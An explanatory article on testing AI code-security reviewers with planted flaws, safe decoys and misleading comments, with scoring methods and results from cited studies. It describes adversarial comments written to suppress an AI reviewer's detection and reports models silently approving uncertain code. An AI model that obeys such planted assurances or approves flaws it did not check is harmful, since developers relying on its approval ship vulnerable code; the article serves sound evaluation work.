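# Testing AI security reviewers with planted vulnerabilities, decoys and misleading text

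## What a planted-flaw test is

A planted-flaw test measures how reliably an AI security reviewer tells vulnerable software from safe software. The reviewer is a language model, with or without tools, that reads code or a design and looks for vulnerabilities or decides whether to approve a change. The test makers, who know the right answers, deliberately put vulnerabilities into some of the material and add safe material that looks dangerous. In places they also write false comments or descriptions about the safety of the material. They want to learn how often the reviewer gets each kind of case right and how much harm its mistakes would do if somebody relied on it.

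Security engineers tested older tools in much the same way long before language models could read code. The stakes are higher now because some people propose relying on AI instead of human reviewers. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, with people stepping in only for risky or unusual ones. It is a position paper and reports no new experiments, but in a team that followed its advice, the AI reviewer's approval would often be the last check before new code went into use.

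### What the reviewer reads and returns

The smallest input a test can use is a single function, a few lines of code shown without the rest of the program. More realistic tests use a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review with a title and description. A reviewer with tools can also open the rest of the repository, which holds all of a project's files. According to Monperrus, an agent can hold in view at once the complete file, the test suite, the history of every function the change touches and the project's documentation. A design reviewer may get no code, only a document that describes the parts of a system and who is allowed to do what with them.

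The reviewer's answers vary as much. For a single function, it may say only whether the code is vulnerable. For a pull request, it can approve, request changes or block the merge. Often it returns a list of written findings, which need some structure to be useful. In *SecureReviewer*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write security comments on code changes. Each comment was supposed to give the type of problem, its cause, its impact and advice on a fix.

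A finding can read well and still be wrong about the flaw. Liu and colleagues show a generated comment that was worded much like the correct one but attributed an access-control problem to the handling of data types. It still scored fairly high on a standard measure of overlapping word sequences. A developer who trusted the comment would have looked in the wrong place.

### An invoice, its owner and a false assurance

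Suppose a web shop lets customers download their invoices. The endpoint, the address where the application accepts these requests, receives an invoice number and checks that the customer is logged in. It then calls a shared function to load the invoice and sends the file back. The program never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so any customer can read someone else's invoice by changing the number in the request. If the makers of a test removed that check on purpose, the missing check is a planted flaw.

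The flaw can be fixed by putting the comparison back, this time inside the shared function, which will then refuse to load an invoice for anyone except its owner. Nothing else changes, so the endpoint still contains no ownership check of its own, but the application is safe. This repaired version is the safe twin of the flawed one. It is also a decoy, meaning material that looks vulnerable but that nobody can exploit. *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* (Black, 2025) describes how common this is in real code. A few lines may seem to let an attacker in, but the program may filter the relevant values elsewhere, or the input may only ever come from a reliable source.

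A reviewer, human or AI, who sees only the endpoint can't tell the two versions apart. A fair test therefore has to supply the shared function too, or accept "cannot tell" as the right answer.

The test makers can also add misleading text, which is a false claim about the safety of the material, to the flawed version. For example, a code comment or a sentence in the pull request's description might state that another part of the application verifies ownership when no other part does. The same sentence would be true of the safe twin, so a reviewer cannot do well by believing every comment or by distrusting every comment. It has to look inside the shared function. All the versions, flawed and safe, each with different accompanying text, form one case family.

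| Reviewer's answer | On the flawed version | On the safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing ownership check | Detection | False alarm |
| Reports only some other problem | Miss | False alarm, unless the other problem is real |
| Approves the code or declares it safe | False clearance | Correct answer |
| Declines to decide | Miss, but without a false assurance | No answer |

A reviewer gets credit for detection only if it reports the planted flaw itself. For example, if the flaw lets customers read each other's invoices, a reviewer might miss it and request changes only because there is no limit on downloads per minute. A scorer that counts any objection as a success would give full credit, but customers could still read each other's invoices after the developer added the limit.

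The US National Security Agency (NSA) met a version of this problem when it built a large test suite for older security tools. According to its guide, *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), evaluators typically ignore reports of flaw types that a test case does not target. Some of those reports are correct, because the test programs contain unintended flaws, but no simple automatic procedure can separate the correct reports from the mistaken ones. Similarly, the safe twin lacks the planted flaw but might have some other weakness.

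False clearance is the more serious miss because the reviewer has approved flawed material or called it safe, and somebody may act on that. If the reviewer approves the invoice change and mentions the download limit as a minor remark, that is still a false clearance, because the approval lets the change through.

A reviewer can also decline to decide. Monperrus concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure about a change will typically admit it, whereas a language model may silently approve it, and proposes that developers train and evaluate reviewers to abstain. A test that reports only the detection rate doesn't show whether a reviewer approved the flaws it failed to detect or abstained on them. Suppose two reviewers each detect 70 of 100 planted flaws. The first approves the remaining 30, while the second passes them to a person. Their detection rates are the same, but only the first has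 let flawed code through. However, a reviewer that abstains on every case saves no one any work, even though it never approves a flaw.

### Why ordinary use gives no score

A team that runs a security reviewer on its own code can check the reviewer's reports and learn how many were right. But it cannot learn how many flaws the reviewer missed, because nobody has a list of them. The team lacks ground truth, the established answer to whether a case is vulnerable and, if so, where.

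In 2008 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of public exercises for static analysis tools, which examine software for weaknesses without running it. The organisers supplied a set of programs, toolmakers ran their own products on them, and the organisers analysed some of the results. The first exercise used ordinary open-source software. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* reports that the results were hard to analyse because the organisers did not know where the weaknesses were.

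By the fifth exercise they were sampling 879 warnings on production programs and reviewing each by hand. From these reviews they could tell how far a user could trust a warning, but not what share of the flaws the tools had found. The same article marks that second measure as not applicable to production software.

Public records of past vulnerabilities fill part of the gap. CVE is a catalogue of individual vulnerabilities in particular products, and CWE is a catalogue of types of weakness. CVE-2009-2559, an example from NIST's article, is a flaw in the network analyser Wireshark that attackers can use to disrupt the program. Its CWE type is a read past the end of a memory buffer. Even this flaw can be classified in more than one way, since another CWE number covers its cause and the US national vulnerability database files it under a broader class. The invoice flaw would go under CWE-862,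 Missing Authorization.

NIST's organisers used CVE records to build pairs of programs, each with an older release containing reported vulnerabilities and a later release that fixed them. This gave them real code with known flaws. But tracing each CVE to the responsible lines took a long time, so they built few pairs, and the records include only flaws that somebody has already found.

Establishing that code is safe is harder still. Liu and colleagues used 585 code changes as the harmless examples in their dataset because human reviewers had left no comments on them. This is a sensible shortcut for training a model to write comments, but it gives weak ground truth for a test of missed flaws, since the reviewers may have missed some themselves. Planting a flaw avoids this problem at the planted location because the test's makers know what they changed and where, though they must also show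 that the change makes the program vulnerable.

### Known-answer suites for static analysis

Tests with known answers, and with something like safe twins, are older than any of the current reviewers. In 2004, researchers working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory extracted 14 small programs from widely used internet servers, each with an exploitable memory error, and made a patched version of each. NIST started its collection in 2005. Black reports that by April 2024 it held over 450,000 programs in five languages, most only a page or two long. Many of the intentionally flawed programs have a repaired counterpart so that users can measure false alarms.

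The best-known part of the collection is Juliet, which the NSA first produced in 2011. The December 2012 version had 61,387 cases in C and C++ covering 118 CWE entries. Each case targets exactly one type of flaw, and nearly every case pairs the flawed code with one or more harmless pieces that do a similar job. The NSA had considered seeding flaws into existing software, but decided this would be too complex and would exercise fewer kinds of code.

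Juliet's guide says that tools may report flaws in its short programs that they would rarely report in natural code. It also says that Juliet treats each type of flaw the same whether it is common or rare in practice, so two tools with similar scores on Juliet may perform very differently elsewhere.

NIST used the Juliet suite in its fourth and fifth exercises. Among eight anonymous tools in the fifth, the most accurate found 56% of the flaws of the types it could detect, but it could detect only 9% of the types in the suite. The tool with the broadest range covered 42% of the types and found a quarter of the flaws within them. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) caution in *SATE VI Report* that false-alarm rates from Juliet may not carry over to production software, because Juliet has roughly one safe case for every flawed one, while production software has far more safe places than flawed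 ones. For their sixth exercise, they injected flaws into full-sized programs to combine known answers with realistic code.

The OWASP Benchmark, from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives decoys more weight than most planted-flaw tests do. It is a Java web application in which every test case is either one real vulnerability or one fake. The first version, in April 2015, had 20,983 cases. A month later its makers revised it so that each category contained both kinds. They cut the 2016 version to 2,740 cases, mainly so that tools that probe a running application could finish the test.

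They argue for including fakes because a tool could find every vulnerability by flagging every line of code, or avoid every false alarm by reporting nothing, and it would be worthless either way. The same argument applies to language models.

Neither suite would have contained the invoice example. NSA left out Missing Authorization, then sixth on a list of the 25 most dangerous software errors, because it was a design issue that did not fit the structure of its test cases. None of the 11 categories in the OWASP Benchmark is access control. These omissions matched what tools could do at the time. NIST's article cites a comparison by Kupsch and Miller between static analysis tools and a thorough manual assessment. The tools found simple implementation bugs but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or the design. The invoice example requires such understanding,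 because a reviewer has to know what an invoice is to see that it should have an owner.

### When the reviewer reads prose

A language model brings some of that knowledge, which it gets from text. It reads comments, names and descriptions alongside the code, which older tools mostly did not. The versioning rules for NIST's collection reflect how those older tools worked. Black explains that a change to a test case's code calls for a new major version number, because even a small change can greatly alter what a tool reports. A change to the comments alone calls for only a new minor version number.

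A reassuring comment above the invoice endpoint would not have changed the results of most static analysis, because it doesn't change what the program does. Older tools did check some comments, though. Juliet has 90 cases of a weakness called "Suspicious Comment", meaning a comment that suggests the code is unfinished or faulty.

For a language model, any text in the code is part of the evidence, including labels that the makers of older test suites could safely leave in. Juliet's flawed functions have the word "bad" in their names and its harmless ones have "good", which makes the results easier to score. Black repeats a warning by do Nascimento that a machine-learning system trained on the suite may learn to classify functions by these names without learning anything about vulnerabilities. A reviewer that reads the names during a test can also get the answer from them. Test makers therefore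 need to remove the labels before running an old suite on a new reviewer. They can then add text that is true in one version and false in another, and see whether the verdict on the same code changes.

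## Planting flaws and proving they are there

A planted flaw has to be real. Suppose the makers of the invoice test delete an ownership check, believing it is the only one, but a second check elsewhere still protects every invoice. A careful reviewer will approve the code, and the makers will count that correct answer as a false clearance. So they need a source of flaws and evidence that an attacker could use each one.

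### Flaws written by experts and by models

Security experts can write the flaws by hand. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, chose this method for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), domain experts wrote flaws that resembled real ones and put them into open-source C and Java projects. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, counts 63 of these flaws across 48 challenge projects in the final round. The set is much smaller than Juliet, which has tens of thousands of cases, but every flaw sits in a full-sized program.

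An expert can also write logic flaws, which most automatic methods cannot produce. *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, a talk by Konstantinov and Iarlykanova at the Black Hat Europe security conference, presented 33 examples for Flask, a Python web framework. In some of them, the program checks the user's permission for one object and then acts on another, which is similar to the invoice flaw. Each example comes with an exploit scenario, and the presenters report that static analysis tools with their built-in rules found none of the flaws. However, handwritten examples tend to be too neat. These were meant for training people and cover one concept at a time, so a reviewer has little harmless code to search through.

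Language models produce candidates much faster, but many are useless. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes an earlier project in which CodeBERT, a small language model for code, generated thousands of altered Java functions. Only about 4% made the program fail in exactly the same way as the original vulnerability. This requirement was strict, and some rejected functions may have been vulnerable in another way. CodeBERT is also far weaker than current models. Still, the only way to identify the 4% was to run the candidates.

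*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) names two weaknesses of its model-injected vulnerabilities. The code's style may change suddenly at the edit, which is one of several clues that a flaw was planted. The paper also assumes that the original GitHub code had no vulnerabilities, so a correct report of an older, natural flaw counted as a false alarm. This assumption is risky, since teams in DARPA's final found 18 real vulnerabilities in the host projects that nobody had planted. The competition's rules gave credit for such finds.

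### Automatic injection

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) presented a system that puts memory errors into C programs without a human or language model writing the individual flaws. The researchers wanted a source of flaws that took less effort than collecting real cases. Assembling the 14 server flaws of 2004 had taken about six months.

LAVA first runs a program on a sample input, such as a file, and tracks where each byte goes. It picks bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, since an attacker can set these to any value without changing the program's path. Next it selects a later operation, such as a memory copy, and adds code that sends the operation out of bounds if those bytes hold one particular value. It then compiles the program and runs it on an input containing that value, which should cause a crash. The program should still run normally on the original input.

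Most of the candidates failed this last check. The team tried 2,000 in each of four programs, and the share that produced a memory error ranged from 9.6% to 53.2%. But each try took only about 16 seconds in the smallest program and nine minutes in the largest.

Some tools find the flaws much more easily than others. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested two tools on 2,265 of them. One was a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. The other worked out mathematically which inputs make the program follow which path. Together they found 41 flaws, with only two in common. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) reports a test of two static analysis tools on 69 copies of one program, each with a single LAVA flaw. Both tools issued many warnings, but none concerned the injected flaws.

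A language model might do well on the same material just because the flaws look odd in the source code. Each one depends on a comparison with an arbitrary number, in code that has no other purpose. LAVA also created some flaws by accident, which the team had to remove before repeating its evaluation. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did not expect LAVA to produce logic errors any time soon, so it could not have made the invoice flaw.

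*EvilCoder* (2020) turns safe code into vulnerable code, whereas LAVA adds new dangerous code. EvilCoder does this by removing security checks, according to *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022). A missing check is much closer to the invoice flaw, but the person or program removing it has to know which checks matter.

### Reversing a security fix

A project's repository often records which lines developers changed to fix a vulnerability. Test makers can undo that change to bring the vulnerability back. The restored flaw is more realistic than an invented one because a developer originally wrote the code that way.

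*Magma* (2020), a suite for testing fuzzers, puts old vulnerabilities into the newest version of each program, which it calls forward-porting. Each program can then contain flaws from many years, with an average of almost 17 flaws per program, while any single old release would contain only a few.

Suppose that two years ago a customer told the web shop that he could read other people's invoices, and a developer added the ownership comparison to the shared function. To reverse this fix, the test makers would go through these steps:

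1. They find the commit, the recorded change that contains the fix, and work out which lines closed the hole. Here the developer added a limit on downloads per minute in the same commit. The limit has nothing to do with ownership, so it stays. If the makers undid the whole commit, they would plant a second flaw by accident, a problem that Magma's makers also warn about.
2. They check whether later commits completed the fix. Perhaps the first one protected only the PDF invoices and the developer dealt with the spreadsheet version a week later.
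3. They copy the current version of the shop and delete the comparison from the shared function in the copy. After two years of other changes the function may have a new name or do more than before, so they usually have to edit it by hand. The untouched current version becomes the safe twin.
4. They look for anything else in the current version that stops one customer from reading another's invoices.
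5. They carry out the attack on both versions and run the shop's ordinary tests on both.
6. They record where the flaw is, what causes it and what an attacker gains. They also take out any old test named after the vulnerability, since it would give the answer away, and keep it for their own use.

Testing with a publicly known vulnerability mainly requires time from someone who understands the fix and can get the program running. The usual problem is that a language model may have read about the vulnerability, or seen the repaired code, during training.

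A tool called FixReverter automates part of the work by looking for three common patterns of security fix and reversing them. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) reports that this produced more than 8,000 flaws in 10 programs. The patterns cover changes in a single place, such as a condition or a loop. Real fixes may span several files and functions, and somebody has to reverse those by hand.

When one program contains many flaws, one flaw can also prevent another from being triggered, because a program that crashes at the first never reaches the second. For a reviewer that reads code, one flaw per copy is still simpler, because the safe twin then differs from the flawed version in only one respect.

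### When another defence remains

Undoing an old fix may not bring back the vulnerability, because the rest of the program has changed since. Suppose that a year after the invoice fix, another developer rewrote the database query to return only the logged-in customer's invoices. If the test makers now delete the comparison from the shared function, an attacker still can't see other customers' invoices. The test makers have created a decoy, and if they label it as flawed, they will mark reviewers wrong for correctly calling it safe.

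Konstantinov and Iarlykanova give an example of two such defences. In their restaurant application, a manager tries to change a price on another restaurant's menu. The program checks that she manages the restaurant named in the request, and the database query then looks only among that restaurant's dishes. She first names her own restaurant, and the query doesn't find the dish, so she names the other restaurant and the permission check rejects her. The application becomes vulnerable only when a new feature lets the two defences read different values from the same request. Someone who looked at only one of the checks could easily report a flaw that isn't there or miss one that is.

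FixReverter's figures suggest that many reversed fixes might not create real vulnerabilities. Its analysis rejected 71% of the possible places to inject a flaw because an attacker's input could not reach them. Fuzzing then reached only 24% of the flaws FixReverter had injected. The other 76% may still include vulnerabilities, since a fuzzer can miss flaws that an attacker could reach, but showing this would take further work. *In the Magma chamber* therefore relies on a working proof of concept for every vulnerability it reintroduces.

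### Exploits, ordinary tests and expert review

The best evidence that a planted flaw is real is an exploit that succeeds on the flawed version and fails on the safe twin. For the invoice flaw, the test makers create two customers, Anna and Ben, and give Anna an invoice. They then log in as Ben and request it, which should work only on the flawed version. They also need to check that the rest of the shop works as it should in both versions, because otherwise the two could differ in more than the flaw.

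| Test | Flawed version | Safe twin | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben requests Anna's invoice | He receives it | The shop refuses | If the results match, either the flaw is not there or the twin is not safe |
| Anna requests her own invoice | She receives it | She receives it | The edit broke the invoice page |
| A visitor who is not logged in requests it | The shop refuses | The shop refuses | The edit removed more than the ownership check |

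The last two rows are functional tests, and both versions have to pass them. If Anna couldn't open her own invoice in the flawed version, a reviewer might reject the code because of the broken page and never notice the security problem.

Vul4J, the collection of real Java vulnerabilities that Garg and Degiovanni used, has such a test for every entry, called a proof-of-vulnerability test. Each one fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. Where a project had no suitable test, Vul4J's creators wrote one from the steps in the CVE report. Many of these flaws are easy to observe because the program throws an error or never finishes. The invoice flaw causes no error. The shop sends Ben the file as it would any other, so the test has to include the rule that he should not receive it.

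Some flaws that cause a crash are also hard to turn into an attack. Every LAVA flaw has an input that triggers it, but Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did not try to turn the crashes into attacks. *Antiproof* (2026), a system that uses language models to find vulnerabilities, produces a proof-of-vulnerability test and a separate proof of exploitability. The second can be much harder to produce, sometimes because an attacker would need to combine several vulnerabilities. A suite that accepts crashes as proof should describe its flaws as memory errors and leave open whether an attacker could exploit them.

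The evidence for the safe twin is weaker than the evidence for the flawed version, because one successful attack proves that a flaw exists, while a failed attack rules out only that attack. Garg and Degiovanni make the same point about repairs, which can pass every available test and still leave another way in. In the invoice example, the makers should at least test the spreadsheet download and any other page that uses the shared function.

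Sometimes the test material can't be run because it is a design document, a single function without its program, or a project that no longer compiles. Test makers then have to rely on experts to confirm the flaw, and these should not be the people who planted it. A sensible procedure is to give at least two experts the versions with and without the flaw, unlabelled, and ask each to write down who the attacker is, what they do and what they gain. If the experts can't agree, the test makers drop the case. Even experts who agree may share a mistaken assumption that trying an exploit would have exposed, such as that no other part of the system checks ownership.

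Even when an exploit works, an expert may have to decide whether the result breaks a rule. If the shop sells to companies and lets an accountant see all of her colleagues' invoices, she does nothing wrong by downloading one. *Antiproof* uses a written threat model, which states which attacks matter for a system, to filter out reports of other attacks. It also notes that maintainers sometimes dismiss vulnerabilities that attackers later exploit. Test makers can avoid most disputes over what counts as a vulnerability by writing down who may read which data and giving the reviewer the same document.

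### Estimating how many natural flaws remain

A team can also plant flaws in its own code to estimate how many real flaws a reviewer missed, based on the share of planted flaws the reviewer finds. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills. It comes from wildlife research, where biologists estimate a fish population by releasing marked fish into a lake and later checking how many of the fish they catch have marks.

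Suppose a team plants 20 flaws. The reviewer finds 15 of them, along with 6 natural flaws. It has found three quarters of the planted flaws, so the team assumes that it has also found three quarters of the natural ones:

*natural flaws in total ≈ natural flaws found × planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found*

That gives 6 × 20 ÷ 15 = 8, which means that about two natural flaws remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on luck. A reviewer that has a 75% chance of finding each of eight natural flaws will find exactly six of them less than a third of the time. If it finds five, the estimate is about 6.7, and if it finds seven, about 9.3. The Air Force report has a more extreme example, in which a tester finds 25 errors in a program with 80 natural and 20 planted ones. If five of those found are planted, the estimate of the natural errors is exactly 80. If four are, it rises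 to 105, and if six are, it falls to 63.

Project managers applied the method to ordinary programming errors to decide whether a product was ready. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997), a magazine column, gives an example in which testers find 31 of 50 planted defects and 600 natural ones. The estimated total is about 967 natural defects, so more than a third are still in the product. The column warns that teams often forget to remove the planted defects, and recommends planting only defects that consist of one or two added lines, which can be removed safely. This is sensible, but it rules out any flaw that consists of a missing check, including the one in the invoice shop.

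The estimate assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. If the reviewer finds 75% of the planted flaws and six natural ones, the team will estimate that there were eight natural flaws and expect two to remain. But if the reviewer found only half of the natural flaws, there were 12, and six remain. Even the Air Force report says that equal difficulty "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". Some errors are much harder to find than others, whoever is looking.

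### Planted and natural flaws compared

This assumption is hard to test fairly because a comparison can only use natural flaws that somebody has already found. *FirmReBugger* (2026), which presents a benchmark for firmware fuzzers, notes that researchers still debate how representative synthetic flaws are.

Garg and Degiovanni compared 15 real vulnerabilities from Vul4J with the 41 artificial versions of them that remained from CodeBERT's thousands of candidates. They told each of 14 language models that a function contained a vulnerability and asked for a repaired version, so the study measures patching, not detection. At least one model repaired 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%), but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). All 14 models did worse on the artificial versions.

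The difference between real and artificial flaws is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Of the 41 artificial cases, 23 are versions of just three vulnerabilities, and according to the study's detailed results, no model repaired those three in their real form either. Without them, the models together repaired 8 of 12 real vulnerabilities (67%) and 10 of 18 artificial ones (56%). Each model individually still did better on the real ones.

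What is left probably has two causes. The real vulnerabilities and their fixes are public, so the models may have learned some of them. For one flaw in an encryption library, all 14 produced the same two-line change as the official fix. The artificial versions also look safer than the real ones, because CodeBERT made them by damaging a repair. In one case, the repaired program checks a finished web path for attempts to reach forbidden directories. The artificial version runs the same check on the wrong variable, so a reader has to notice that the defence does nothing. This could make such flaws harder to detect as well, though the study did not test that.

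*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to studying detection. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. Some of the errors were security flaws, but most were ordinary bugs. For one set of tests, contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The other set had natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had noticed.

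The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch, but the way the team collected the two sets explains much of the difference. People had already caught every natural bug in this comparison. The contractors who inserted bugs had access to an AI critic and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. So the comparison cannot show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general. It also leaves out natural bugs that people had missed, which Mills's formula is supposed to count as well. To look for such missed errors, the team separately ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated flawless. Where the model reported a problem, people who rechecked the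 answer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered its rating. But without a full list of the errors in those answers, this result does not provide a detection rate to compare with the one for inserted bugs.

The study shows that the choice of bugs can change how good a reviewer looks. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of cases. The basic form of CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. This was partly because ChatGPT had much more training, and CriticGPT did better on natural bugs too when compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount. But McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on inserted bugs, had learned to leave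 out many types of error that were rare among them. A team that trained its reviewer on planted flaws and then used similar ones in Mills's formula could therefore underestimate how many natural flaws remain in its code.

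## Arranging the test cases and computing the scores

Once test makers have code with a working flaw and a safe version of the same code, they have to decide what text the reviewer will see with each. In a crossed design, they pair each version with every kind of text. They can then compare two cases that differ in only one way and attribute any difference in the reviewer's answers to that one change, apart from chance variation between runs.

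### Six versions of one case

The invoice shop case uses two sentences that are almost the same. The accurate one says that the endpoint checks whether the customer is logged in, which is true of both versions of the code. The misleading one says that the endpoint checks whether the customer owns the invoice, which is false of both versions, because even in the safe twin the ownership check is in the shared function. Each version of the code appears with the accurate sentence, with the misleading sentence and with no text, which makes six combinations in the case family.

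The right answer depends only on the code. The reviewer should report the missing check in all three flawed versions and approve all three safe ones. It is even better if the reviewer approves a safe version and also points out that its comment is wrong.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Flawed and safe code, same text | Whether the reviewer responds to the flaw itself |
| No text and accurate text, same code | The effect of having a comment at all |
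| Accurate and misleading text, flawed code | How far the false claim changes detection and false clearance |
| Accurate and misleading text, safe code | How far the false claim changes false alarms |

The accurate and misleading texts should match in length, tone and position, or the comparison will measure those differences too. If the accurate text points out the vulnerability, the comparison will combine the help from that hint with the harm from the misleading text. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026), for example, tested eight models on flawed code with various kinds of comment, and its accurate comments included explicit warnings about the vulnerability.

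The reviewer should see each version in a fresh session. In *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, the model sees the vulnerable and repaired functions together and labels both. This is a different task because the model can compare the two, and even their lengths may help it guess. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026), the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs.

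If test makers save money by adding misleading text only to the flawed code, they may miss a reviewer that treats any assurance as a reason for suspicion. On flawed code, this reviewer seems to resist the misleading text because it keeps reporting flaws whatever the comments claim. Its false alarms appear only on safe code with the same comments.

Thornton's study had 100 flawed samples and no safe ones. One model, DeepSeek Chat, detected 89 of the flaws when the samples had no comments and 93 when they had comments written to suppress detection. The gain may well be due to chance. If it is real, the comments could have made the model read more carefully or flag more samples whether or not they were flawed. We can't tell which without safe samples.

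Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did include correct material in *Beyond Accuracy*, though their experiment was not about code. They asked five language models to audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how thoroughly an assistant had checked them. The most elaborate account claimed that the assistant had gone back and confirmed one particular requirement. That claim was false whenever the recommendation broke a requirement.

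The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail in the account. When customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the models also rejected 39% of the good recommendations when there was no account and 60% when the account was most elaborate. One model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the reviews reduced these false alarms, but in three of the five models they still rose with the detail of the account. A test with only bad recommendations would have made all five models look nearly perfect. But the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible, so the experiment doesn't show how such claims affect the search for a well-hidden flaw.

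### Counting the answers

Five scores cover most of what people report:

- The **detection rate**, *H*, is the share of flawed cases in which the reviewer reports the planted flaw.
- The **false clearance rate** is the share of flawed cases that the reviewer approves or declares safe.
- The **false alarm rate**, *F*, is the share of safe cases in which the reviewer reports a vulnerability.
- **Precision** is the share of the reviewer's alarms that are correct.
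- **Youden's index**, *J*, is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate: *J = H − F*.

The detection and false clearance rates need not add up to 100%, because a reviewer can also abstain or object to something else.

The statistician W. J. Youden suggested his index in 1950 for medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that flags flawed and safe code equally often. The table compares four reviewers that give only a verdict. Half the cases in the suite contain flawed code and half contain safe code.

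| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Precision | Accuracy | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | undefined | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Flags 90% of flawed and 30% of safe cases | 90% | 30% | 75% | 80% | 0.60 |

On a balanced suite, accuracy exposes the reviewer that flags everything, because, as AWS's *The state of AI for security* notes, such a model gets only about half of the answers right. But F1, a common score that combines precision and detection rate, treats it quite kindly:

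*F1 = 2 × precision × H ÷ (precision + H)*

If half the test cases are vulnerable, a reviewer that flags every case has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Flagging cases by coin flip gives an F1 of only 0.50, although neither method uses any information about the code.

Real models also benefit on F1 from flagging both a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six collections of such pairs. F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only weakly with how often it judged both correctly (0.16). On their main collection, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1, at 0.672 and 0.667. But GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and judged only 11% of pairs correctly, while Grok 4.3 judged 25% correctly.

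Requiring the reviewer to name the planted flaw makes it harder to score well by flagging everything, though a reviewer could still list every weakness it can think of for every case. The requirement can also distort Youden's index. Suppose a reviewer never notices the missing ownership check but objects to the same harmless line in every version. Its detection rate is 0% and its false alarm rate is 100%, so *J* is −1, as if it had systematically confused flawed code with safe code. To avoid this, test makers should base both rates on reports of the planted flaw. In this example, only a report of a missing ownership check on the safe twin would count as a false alarm for *J*, and they would report all other false alarms separately.

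### Scoring the pair as a unit

A test can also require the reviewer to get both versions right to earn credit. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced this method with PrimeVul, a large collection of C and C++ functions from real security fixes. Each pair of verdicts has one of four outcomes. The last column gives the expected share for a reviewer that ignores the code and flags any function with probability *p*, a baseline that Cichoń and Dmitruk use.

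| Outcome | Flawed version | Safe twin | Share if flagging at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | Flagged | Cleared | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | Flagged | Flagged | *p*² |
| Both benign (P-B) | Cleared | Cleared | (1 − *p*)² |
| Reversed (P-R) | Cleared | Flagged | *p*(1 − *p*) |

Flagging everything now scores zero, because every pair ends up as P-V (both functions flagged). Flipping a coin for each function gets 25% of pairs right, which is more than 65 of the 68 models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study did. Random guessing isn't better reviewing, though. It scores higher because most of the models gave both functions the same answer much of the time, while coin flips give different answers for half the pairs, with half of those right and the other half reversed.

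Subtracting the reversed pairs (P-R) from the correct pairs (P-C) removes this advantage and gives Youden's index again. The detection rate is P-C plus P-V, and the false alarm rate is P-V plus P-R, so the difference is P-C minus P-R.

Subtracting the reversed pairs can change which model looks better. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.7% of pairs right, compared with 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of pairs, while Opus reversed only 1.9%, so Opus had the higher *J* (0.158 compared with 0.095). For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for *J* included zero.

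These figures come from single C and C++ functions, and some pairs can't be decided without the surrounding program. The study also has no human results for comparison. It shows how much the choice of score matters, but not how well the same models would do with access to the whole project.

### Ability and readiness to flag

Reviewers can differ in how well they recognise flaws or in how much evidence they need before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people detect faint signals, has a separate measure for each.

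The sensitivity and bias scores are based on a model in which the reviewer has some level of suspicion about each case and flags the case when that level passes a threshold. The levels for safe cases form a bell curve, and those for flawed cases form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative *c* means that the reviewer flags cases readily, and a positive *c* means that it requires stronger suspicion.

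*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2*

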